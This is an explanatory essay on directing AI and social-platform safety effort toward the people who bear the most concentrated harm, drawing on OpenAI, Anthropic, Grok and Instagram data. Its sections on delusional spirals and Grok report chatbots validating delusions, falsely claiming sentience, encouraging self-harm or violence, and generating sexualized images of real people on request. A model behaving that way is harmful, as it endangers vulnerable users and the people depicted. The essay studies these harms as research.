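# Allocating AI safety effort by where harm is concentrated

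## What does it mean to direct safety effort by harm concentration?

Directing safety effort by harm concentration means giving more of an AI product's testing, training and protection to the people who bear most of its harm. Harm can fall very unevenly. A chatbot may serve nearly all of its users well and leave a few much worse off, and a safety score that averages over all users, messages or test prompts will barely reflect the harm to those few. Mean-focused evaluation uses such an average, while tail-focused evaluation measures outcomes for the worst-affected users or the rarest and worst outputs, so the same product can pass one and fail the other.

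Social media companies faced this choice years before AI companies did, so much of the evidence concerns Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and Twitter. Medicine has long faced a version of the same problem in deciding whether to treat the patients at highest risk, as has criminology in deciding whether to guard the few addresses where most crime happens.

### The work of a safety team

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company protects users of its chatbot, Claude. The safety team writes the rules on what people may use the model for. It also advises the staff who train the model on how it should respond to difficult requests. For conversations about self-harm, the team worked with ThroughLine, which specializes in online crisis support. Before a release, the team tests the model on clear rule violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other models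 grade the answers, and people check the grades. After release, classifiers (models that each detect one kind of harmful content) scan conversations as they happen. The team can then alter the model's instructions, block a response, warn the user or close the account.

Changes to the product itself belong on the same list. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) mentions reminders to take a break during long sessions, and a system that passes sensitive conversations to safer models.

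All of this work draws on limited computing power, expert time and staff. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, without using too much computing power or acting against harmless conversations. For its 2025 update, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, and psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 responses about serious mental health situations. A psychiatrist reviewing conversations about mania has less time for conversations about, say, eating disorders. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Olson (2026) suggested that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The estimate is rough, but teams anywhere near that size must leave some problems for later.

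### Measuring concentration

Harm concentration is the degree to which total harm falls on a small share of people. Suppose two products have 1,000,000 users each. Every user of product A loses 1 unit of welfare, while 1,000 users of product B lose 1,000 units each and the rest lose nothing. Total harm is 1,000,000 units for both products, so the average is the same, at 1 unit per user. Their top shares differ, because the most affected 0.1% of users bear 0.1% of the harm in product A and all of it in product B.

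Researchers often summarize the whole distribution as well as its top. They order people from least to most affected and plot the cumulative share of harm against the cumulative share of people, which gives a Lorenz curve. If everyone is harmed equally, the curve is a straight diagonal, and the more unequal the harm, the further the curve falls below that diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It is 0 for product A and 0.999 for product B.

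A high concentration figure is less remarkable than it sounds. In *Compared to what?*, Eck, Lee and colleagues (2017) compared how concentrated crime is among places, offenders and victims, then compared crime with other things that cluster, such as gun ownership and earthquake energy. They found that crime was not unusually concentrated and advised researchers to assume concentration until data suggest otherwise. Their Cincinnati figures also show how rarity alone can produce concentration. About 83% of the city's 115,769 addresses had no crime, while every neighborhood had at least a little, so crime looked far more concentrated by address than by neighborhood.

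The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If a harm affects one user in a thousand at random, 0.1% of users will bear all of it, even though everyone faced the same risk. Product B's 1,000 victims could have been harmed by chance in this way, or they could have been high-risk users, people more likely than most to be harmed because of age, illness, circumstances or pattern of use. The top share is the same in both cases, but only in the second could a safety team have known whom to protect.

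### Sufferers, perpetrators and outputs

A top share can describe the people who suffer harm, the accounts that cause it, or the model outputs that do the damage. In practice these three kinds of concentration differ, and a remedy for one may do little about another.

Harm can be concentrated in a few accounts. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and counted 688,418 items that it classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten accounts had posted 20.5% of them. The most prolific of the ten mostly repeated near-identical text, and only 35% of its output was harmful, so it topped the list because it posted so much. Figures like these make it attractive to target a few accounts. Martinez, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Ravenous wolves revisited*, describe the same reasoning behind many crime prevention strategies, which is that focusing on the few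 offenders who commit most crimes will prevent the most crime with the fewest resources.

Harm caused by a few accounts can still reach many people. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) reports that only 3.1% of the accounts that comment on Reddit had posted a toxic comment, but 55.2% of accounts had taken part in a thread containing one. The group causing harm is also not always small. In the Twitter sample studied in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), toxic posting was unevenly distributed across users, but a significant fraction of them had posted at least some highly toxic tweets.

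Rare outputs pose a different problem because ordinary tests miss them. If a model fails once in ten million requests, a test of ten thousand requests will almost certainly find nothing, but a product that handles a billion will fail about a hundred times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to draw out a given bad behavior. The highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of requests, so they could forecast failures across up to a thousand times more requests than they had tested.

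Rare outputs don't necessarily harm a particular kind of person. Instructions for making a dangerous chemical, for example, could lead to injuries among people who have never used the product. A common output can also harm only a few people. Warm agreement with whatever a user believes may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone who is developing a delusion. Deciding whom to protect therefore starts with identifying who is harmed, then considers which people and outputs cause that harm.

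### Harm, signs of risk and exposure

Realized harm is injury or loss that has happened. An AI company seldom sees it, because a suicide attempt or a lost job happens outside the chat. The company can see risk indicators, such as talk of suicide in a chat, which suggest that harm may be present or near. These indicators do not show that the product caused any harm. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any product with enough users will have some conversations that contain them. A person who mentions suicide to a chatbot may come away worse, better or unchanged, and someone else may come to harm without mentioning it.

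Exposure is a further step removed from harm. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence on tweets from Russian influence accounts around the 2016 US presidential election. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, yet exposure was not associated with changes in voters' attitudes or behavior. Budak and colleagues still recommend holding platforms accountable for the heaviest consumers of false and extreme content, where they think real-world harm is most likely. They treat concentrated exposure as a guide to where to look for harm.

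Even a well-chosen indicator yields different rates depending on whether one divides by messages or by users. Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot 100 messages in a week, and ten of those 100,000 messages show signs of a crisis. The rate per message is 0.01%. If one person wrote all ten, the rate per user is 0.1%; if ten people wrote one each, it is 1%. The per-message rate cannot distinguish one person in deep trouble from ten people having a brief bad moment. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. Some danger is not visible in any single message. In a later account of its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI describes signals that are spread across messages and become clear only over time.

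Social platforms also tend to count by item. Their usual measure, prevalence, is the share of content views that went to rule-breaking content. The Integrity Institute's *Meaningful Platform Transparency* calls prevalence the most useful metric for company staff, who use it to set goals and compare versions of a product, but argues that the public needs to know how many people saw harmful material and how often. Tech Policy Press' *Making Social Media Safer Requires Meaningful Transparency* adds that typical Instagram users can view thousands of items a month, so a very small prevalence can still mean hundreds of millions of harmful exposures. At a prevalence of 0.02%, someone who views 5,000 items a month would see one harmful item on average. The average would be the same if one person in a hundred saw 100 harmful items and the other 99 saw none.

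### Bak-Coleman's argument about averages

Joseph Bak-Coleman, who studies collective behavior, argued against relying on averages to judge harm in a 2021 article for The Conversation. Facebook's parent company, Meta, was then under pressure over leaked internal research, and its defenders cited surveys that found at most minor effects on users. Bak-Coleman saw no conflict between those surveys and reports of serious damage.

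Bak-Coleman asked readers to imagine that Instagram helps people who are already doing well, by giving them affirmation and contact with friends, but hurts a minority who are depressed or lonely. If 90 of 100 users gain 0.1 points on a well-being scale and the other 10 lose 0.9 points, the average change is zero, and a study of the average user would find no effect. The scales can also hide severity. On a scale from one to five, he noted, a "one" might come from a person after a minor breakup or from a person who urgently needs help to stay alive. He compared relying on averages to older defenses of dangerous products, which pointed out that most people who have smoked a cigarette do not die of lung cancer and most patients who take opioids do not die of an overdose.

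The argument establishes that a small average effect is compatible with severe harm to a minority. Whether a given product works this way has to be checked with data on individuals, and the evidence is mixed. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* also argues that a tiny average can combine strongly positive and strongly negative effects. *Dynamics of adolescents' smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral* summarizes an analysis of 2,155 reports that adolescents gave over a week. The analysis linked passive social media use with feeling better for 46% of the adolescents, worse for 10% and neither for 44%. This pattern resembles Bak-Coleman's imagined Instagram, but the results of a 100-day study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, do not. That study also found a small average effect, but 64.3% of its adolescents had lower well-being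 on days when they used social media more, and only 11.3% had higher. So a small average can also come from mild harm to a majority. Neither set of percentages measures how badly anyone fared, which a claim about concentrated harm would need to show.

There are other reasons to distrust small average effects, but not all of them support focusing on a small group of users. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that giving up a platform for a few weeks in a trial cannot undo changes that took years, just as a week without a language app would not erase a language someone had learned. They too want researchers to examine differences between users. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that a teenager who quits alone still lives among friends who have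 not quit, and that mass adoption may harm teenagers who never joined. If Felton is right, counts of affected users leave out non-users who are also affected, and the harm may be broad enough that protecting a selected group would miss much of it.

### Whether effort should follow harm

Supporters of targeting, such as Eck and colleagues, argue that scarce resources should go where they produce the most benefit, and conclude that police should apply them where crime is most concentrated. Critics dispute this inference because the place with the most harm may not be where an extra hour of work prevents the most harm.

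Perfect protection for 1,000 users would save only 1,000 of the million units lost in product A, but it could save all of them in product B. Concentration therefore limits how much a targeted measure, one that applies only to people the team has identified as high-risk, can achieve. How much it does achieve depends on whether the team can find those people and whether the measure helps them. In product B, if the team finds half of them and prevents a fifth of their losses, it saves 100,000 units. A universal measure, one that applies to all users, would save 150,000 if it prevented 15% of everyone's losses.

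Evidence from other fields supports the critics on the main point. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reanalyzes five randomized trials, which tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and licorice for sore throats after surgery. It compares helping the people with the worst expected outcomes with helping the people who would benefit most. In most of the trials, people at higher risk did benefit more on average, but the relationship was noisy. When individual benefit could be estimated accurately, selecting by benefit did substantially better, even for a policymaker who cares more about people who are worse off. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a larger difference in a large trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. The treatment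 cut cardiovascular risk by 9.36 percentage points among patients whom a model expected to benefit, compared with 1.65 points among patients whom doctors would have picked for high blood pressure.

Accurate estimates of whom a measure would help can be hard to get. Sharma and Wilder simulated good estimates by letting their model see part of the outcomes in advance, but the data that most of the trials had actually collected were not enough to produce them. A safety team may know which users are at risk but have little idea which of them a given measure would help, and risk is then a defensible guide. There can also be reasons other than efficiency to help the worst-off first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an unemployment program in which predictions of who would stay on benefits longest were little help in identifying whom its services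 would benefit, but allows that in some domains there are strong moral grounds for putting people at high risk first.

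## Who is harmed by AI systems, as far as has been measured?

Signs of risk appear in a small share of chatbot users and conversations. Researchers know much less about how many of those people come to harm, or how much of that harm the chatbot causes. AI companies can scan millions of conversations but rarely see what happens afterward. Independent researchers have studied people who say a chatbot harmed them, and these studies describe the cases in detail but don't measure how common they are. Other victims never used the product, such as the women whose photographs Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, turned into sexualized images in early 2026.

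### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who show each of three risk indicators in a given week. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* did the same for the first two rows.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
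|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Depending on the overlap, the total is between 1.2 million and 3 million people a week. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

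Detection errors can badly distort estimates of anything this rare. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 500 users in a million are in crisis, and a detector catches 450 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag about 1,450 people, fewer than a third of them in crisis, and the estimated rate would be almost three times the true rate. OpenAI tolerates some false positives because a stricter detector would miss more of the people in danger. It also warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users do.

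A weekly rate doesn't show how many different people have these signs over a longer period. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, a safety team would be dealing with a fairly stable group. If a different 1.2 million did so each week, more than 60 million people would show these signs in a year, and their earlier conversations might have given little warning.

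### The heaviest users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examined whether heavy use makes people worse off, which counting signs of distress doesn't show. It reports two studies run jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The usage data are from late 2024, so they describe older models and a ChatGPT with about half the users it had a year later.

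The first study compared "power users" with a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking with ChatGPT aloud. The researchers selected power users on a rolling basis, adding the 1,000 people who had sent the most Advanced Voice messages on a given day and keeping them in the group for the rest of the study. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for affective cues, such as pet names, expressions of affection and requests for emotional support.

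Power users triggered the classifiers more often than the random sample did, in some cases more than twice as often. The two groups differed less in their survey answers. The survey drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users, who were only slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend. Most people in both groups did not consider it one.

The cues were also unevenly spread among the power users. Phang and colleagues looked more closely at about 6,000 of them who held most of their conversations in English. For most cues, the majority of these users rarely or never showed them. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers concluded that a few users account for a disproportionate share of emotional use.

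That finding is about emotional use, which may be good for a person. The researchers also ranked users separately for each cue, so the people who most often sought support may not have been those who most often expressed affection. Because they selected heavy users by voice messages, they might have missed someone who typed to ChatGPT for hours every night. Over time, the rate of affective cues held steady or fell for most heavy users and rose for a minority. The researchers couldn't tell from the data whether ChatGPT or events in those users' lives caused the rise.

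The second study was a 28-day randomized trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but socialized less. Participants in the top deciles of time spent using ChatGPT socialized less by the end and reported more emotional dependence and more problematic use (signs of compulsive or unhealthy use).

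This is suggestive, but the researchers did not assign how long people used ChatGPT. People who were already struggling may have turned to it more, and participants who began the study lonelier showed more affective cues in their conversations. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without it. Among participants who started with high emotional dependence and problematic use, both measures fell more with the engaging voice than with text, which is evidence against the assumption that an engaging chatbot is worst for people already at risk.

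The trial was also too small to measure the rarest harms well. At the weekly rate of 0.07% that OpenAI later reported, fewer than one of the 981 participants would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The heaviest-using tenth was about 98 people, enough to detect a modest shift in dependence but not a severe outcome that affects one user in several thousand. More than 60% of recruits didn't finish, and those who had the worst month could easily be among them.

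### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

The closest equivalent is Anthropic's study of its own chatbot, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It used AI models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the chance of a conversation distorting a user's beliefs or leading the user to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI.

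The most common severe form was reality distortion potential, in which Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Users showed severe vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. Vulnerable users also had higher rates of disempowerment potential. (In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with this potential got more approval than average.)

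Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. Software conversations therefore pull down the average over all of Claude's traffic, which understates the rate in conversations about relationships. The 8% includes moderate cases and all three forms, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 0.076%.

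Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had already affected users. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. These are among the few large-scale figures that come close to measuring realized harm. The researchers think both are probably too low, because users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so, and most users with distorted beliefs still held them.

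The ratings also have limits. On a four-level scale from none to severe, the main classifier came within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, but this measure counts a conversation as a match even if a person rated it moderate and the classifier rated it severe. For a category as rare as severe reality distortion, a modest number of such errors would change the rate considerably.

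The researchers examined each conversation separately, partly to protect privacy, so they couldn't tell whether any came from the same person. The 1,140 severe conversations might have come from 1,140 people, or from 100 people with about eleven each. Someone who starts fifty conversations a week is fifty times as likely to appear in a random sample as someone who starts one, so a rate per conversation gives heavy users more weight than a rate per person would.

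### Cases of delusion

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs obtained from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or from their families. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 conversations per person. If a company sampled conversations without linking those from the same person, one of these people could appear as hundreds of separate cases.

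The researchers developed 28 codes to classify what users and chatbots wrote, had an AI model apply them, and checked a sample by hand. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and, in 37.5%, told users that their ideas had grand significance. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

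Explicit statements of suicidal thoughts were rare even here. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 such messages, fewer than 0.02% of the total, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% for ChatGPT as a whole. The two figures come from different detectors, and Moore and colleagues deliberately made theirs strict. Even so, the comparison suggests that the share of a person's messages that mention suicide is a poor guide to how much danger they are in.

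When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts toward others, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. Moore and colleagues report in their summary that the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but they give the figure as 17% in one passage of the paper.

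Many of the participants behind these percentages came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions. The logs therefore can't be used to estimate how often delusions occur among ordinary users, or how often similar conversations end harmlessly. Most of the messages that the researchers could trace to a model involved GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. But *DelusionEval* (2026) finds that more recent chatbots still show the behaviors associated with delusional spirals, using a test built from the transcripts of 18 users who reported such spirals.

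Moore and colleagues cite two other partial counts of people harmed. A review of psychiatrists' case notes found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, and seven lawsuits were filed against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that included delusions and suicide. Adding these numbers together would not give a meaningful total, because the same person could appear in more than one count and all of them omit people who never reach a psychiatrist, a lawyer or a research team.

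### How much harm the chatbot adds

Someone who becomes delusional while using a chatbot might have become delusional anyway. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who used no chatbot or a safer version, and none of the studies of signs and cases makes that comparison. Moore and colleagues found, for example, that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply absorbed may both talk longer and express more affection.

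The logs still suggest that the chatbots probably contributed in at least some cases. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it in return and to claim sentience. When one user wanted to kill employees of an AI company, the chatbot suggested that he first try to revive his AI girlfriend and then take revenge if he still wanted to. Messages like these would be dangerous regardless of what first made the user unwell.

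Moore and colleagues also cite evidence of benefit from a randomized trial, in which a purpose-built therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. General chatbots may not do as well, but the trial shows that a vulnerable person's use of a chatbot is not in itself evidence of harm. Researchers have still barely measured whether chatbots do more harm or good for the 1.2 million OpenAI users a week who show signs of suicidal planning.

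The evidence for concentration is much stronger for risk indicators than for harm the product causes. AI companies are best placed to narrow this gap, since they can follow usage over time. Moore and colleagues want them to give outside researchers anonymized records of harmful events and of borderline cases where nobody reported harm. Researchers could then compare people who showed the same early signs but had different outcomes.

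### Victims of Grok's sexualized images

In the Grok case, the product's contribution to the harm is clear, but the number of victims is uncertain. On X, people can publicly ask Grok to alter a photograph, and it posts the result in the same thread. In late December 2025, users began sending it large numbers of requests to undress women and children in real photographs or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

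In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The newspaper used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 of the images, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

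The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, reached a higher figure by including men and children. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualized, which it scaled up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It also found 101 sexualized images of children in the sample, which implies more than 23,000 overall. In an independent count, the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour during one day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That comes to roughly 160,000 a day, compared with an average of 200,000 in the Times estimate.

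These are all counts of images, and one person may appear in many. Conger and colleagues mention that Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, or about eleven per person. Nobody has published a comparable ratio for Grok. The group's criteria also covered what an image showed, such as underwear or a sexual pose, but not whether the person had consented, so the counts may include images that users requested of themselves.

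*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined public Grok conversations from February and March 2026, after X had limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users and said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Of 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image, the researchers confirmed 1,526 (about 3%) in which a user asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok complied. In all but 57 of these, the user referred to the person as someone other than themselves. The 3% can't be compared with the 65% from January to measure how well the restrictions worked, because the January figure counted sexualized content of any kind.

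A few users made a disproportionate share of the requests. Of the 839 users involved in the 1,526 cases, nine accounted for 20.3% of cases and the 170 repeat requesters for 56.2%. Removing all 170 would still have left about 44% of the cases. The true number of repeat requesters is probably higher, because a sample will catch some of them only once.

The known targets were more spread out. The two most common names, both celebrities, each appeared in 28 conversations, less than 2% of the total. About 81% of the people targeted were feminine-presenting, and 22.7% appeared to be private individuals. That last figure is uncertain, because the model that assigned public roles was right only 52% of the time in a check, and Fontana and colleagues think it may be too low. They could also identify only public figures by name, so they would have missed a private person whom the same user targeted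 repeatedly.

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies in November 2026, alleging that they had left out standard safeguards to attract users, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The company behind Grok blamed "bad actors" and said it had acted promptly to tighten protections. The nine most active users in the data lend some support to the company's account, but the hundreds who appear only once fit the states' account better, because they suggest that Grok made this kind of abuse easy for people who weren't persistent abusers.

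A per-user rate doesn't show how many people were victims. Fontana and colleagues found that 4.2% of the people who asked Grok for images had obtained at least one sexualized image of a real person. That rate would be the same whether a user targeted one woman or ten, and it leaves out victims who never used Grok. Scanning chats for signs of distress would miss those victims too. Complaints may also be an unreliable guide for a safety team, because victims who expect a report to fail have little reason to file one. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity and none were removed within three weeks, while images reported for copyright infringement were removed quickly.

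## What do social platforms' records show about who bears the harm?

Social platforms record in detail who saw what and for how long, and leaks, lawsuits and academic studies have made some of these records public. They show that a very small share of users accounts for most of the viewing of false and extremist content. Unwanted sexual advances, exposure to hate and compulsive use affect many more people, and the differences between age groups are fairly modest.

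### False and extreme content

The clearest cases of concentration come from studies that Budak and colleagues reviewed. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US presidential election, so the average user in that group saw about 400 times as many of these links as the average user outside it. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020, which works out to a ratio of about 60.

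Rarity explains part of the YouTube figure, since fewer than 10% of viewers saw any video from an extremist channel that autumn. Rarity explains much less of the Twitter figure, because untrustworthy sources supplied 6.7% of the political links that people saw during the campaign. If those links had been distributed at random, someone who saw 100 of them would have seen six or seven from untrustworthy sources. Instead, 1% of users had 80% of the exposures to these sources, so something must have drawn a few people to the sites or pushed the sites toward them.

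Budak and colleagues think demand is the main cause. They interpret recent research as showing that recommendation algorithms, on average, push users toward more moderate content and offer extreme content mostly to people who have already sought it out. They add that effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly, so harm is more likely to build up in people who see this material repeatedly. They therefore want to hold platforms accountable for what happens in the tails of the distribution. They also want companies to share data on how concentrated exposure is, and to test which product features contribute to it among heavy consumers.

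The underlying studies mostly classify whole websites or channels, and they typically lack data on what people view inside mobile apps. Untrustworthy sites also publish accurate articles, so classifying whole sites can overcount false content, while a list that omits some sites will undercount it. The victims may also not be the heaviest viewers. If extremist videos lead someone to commit a hate crime, the person attacked may never have used YouTube.

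Budak and colleagues limit their conclusions to false and inflammatory content. They exclude other possible harms of social media, including harm to mental health. The best-known evidence on those other harms comes from Instagram users.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Between June 27 and July 8, 2021, Arturo Bejar surveyed almost 240,000 Instagram users about 22 kinds of harm. Bejar had been a senior engineering director at Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and had returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. The survey is called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF).

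The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that also counted Grok's images, later obtained a copy. According to CCDH's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, 11.9% of respondents had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. In the same period, 30.3% had seen misinformation, 25.3% had witnessed hate and 6.7% had seen content about self-harm.

Teenagers reported more of these experiences than older adults did. That week, 54.1% of users aged 13 to 15 and 57.3% of those aged 16 and 17 had encountered at least one kind of harm, compared with 43.5% at ages 35 to 44 and 31.2% at 45 and over. The highest rate is less than twice the lowest. Being young seems to have made little difference to the rate of unwanted advances. In an interview for Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, Bejar said that 13% of the 13- to 15-year-olds had received one that week,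 compared with the 11.9% for all ages.

These rates don't measure severity. An advance from a stranger may be far more dangerous to a 13-year-old than to an adult, and the "at least one harm" figure counts someone who saw a false news story the same as someone who was sexually harassed. A safety team could reasonably put young teenagers first because the harm to them may be more severe, but it would leave out most of the people who receive advances unless young teenagers made up most of Instagram's users.

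As with OpenAI's weekly figures, the share of users affected over a longer period depends on whether the same people are affected each week. If they are, 88.1% of users would never receive an advance. If the recipients were instead chosen at random each week, about 40% of users would receive at least one within four weeks.

Advances seem to have been more clustered than chance would produce. Respondents who had received any reported three or four on average, or roughly 0.4 per person across the whole survey. If that many advances had been spread at random, about a third of respondents would have received at least one, nearly three times the share who did. One persistent sender could have sent the same person several advances, so the clustering doesn't prove that the recipients were at higher risk beforehand.

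Advances were more concentrated by feature than by age. Of the users who had received them, 68.6% said it happened in Instagram's direct messages, so a change to messaging could protect most recipients without anyone having to predict who they would be.

### Prevalence and the dispute over it

Meta's public reports rely on prevalence, the share of content views that went to rule-breaking content. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* explains that the company samples the content people see and labels it to estimate how much broke the rules. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view.

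Meta chose views as the denominator because content causes harm by being seen. A count of posts would treat a post that reaches a huge audience within hours the same as one that stays online for years without being viewed. The sample can also include content that no user reported and no system detected, so the measure doesn't depend on Meta having already caught the violation.

Meta compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The comparison works for the platform as a whole but not for individuals. Neighbors breathe roughly the same air, but Instagram and Facebook assemble a different feed for each user, so some feeds can contain a lot of harmful content even when the average is low.

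Later in 2021, according to CCDH, a senior Meta executive said hate speech made up 0.05% of content views on Facebook. This doesn't contradict the 11.9% figure, which concerns sexual advances on Instagram. The closest survey figure is the 25.3% of Instagram users who had witnessed hate in the past week, but it also comes from a different app.

Most of the gap could arise because 0.05% is a share of views and 25.3% is a share of users. At a prevalence of 0.05%, one view in 2,000 is of hate speech. If each user viewed 600 items in a week and the hateful ones were scattered at random, about 26% of users would see at least one. Both figures could therefore be right even if Meta and its users agreed on what hate speech is.

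Meta's prevalence figures and the user survey probably don't measure the same thing, since Meta counts only content that breaks its rules, while survey respondents decided for themselves what counted as hate. Respondents also had to remember what they had seen and when, and some will have gotten it wrong. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal article, Bejar argued that the gap between low prevalence and what users reported showed that Meta's definitions were off. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the survey had covered users worldwide and had not defined unwanted advances precisely. Stone's objection is fair, but a more precise definition would not by itself make Meta's prevalence figures include advances that arrive in private messages and break no rule.

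Meta also denies neglecting what users reported. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Stone called it "absurd" to suggest that surveys and prevalence figures conflict, and said the company acts on both. Bejar said that managers who had built careers on improving prevalence figures resisted the idea that the approach was failing.

The choice of denominator can also make a harm look too large. Budak and colleagues note that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election but made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. The count of people reached gives little indication of how much each person saw, and because the percentage is an overall share, it can't show whether a few people saw a great deal. Finding the people most exposed would require a platform to publish the distribution of views per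 person.

### Body image and what teenagers see

Prevalence leaves out permitted content that may still hurt some users. The best-documented example is content about bodies. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal quoted a 2019 internal slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Meta's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) responded that this meant one in three of the girls who said they were already experiencing body image issues. On the other 11 issues in the slide, including loneliness, anxiety and eating issues, girls who had the problem more often said that Instagram made it better than worse.

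Under Meta's correction, the affected group is smaller, but the harm is more concentrated because it falls on girls who were already struggling. On the other 11 issues, some girls may feel much worse even if more feel better, as in Bak-Coleman's example.

A later Meta study also examined what teenagers had seen on Instagram. Researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually sampled the content shown to them over three months. Reuters reviewed the internal document, and Deccan Chronicle published the Reuters report as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

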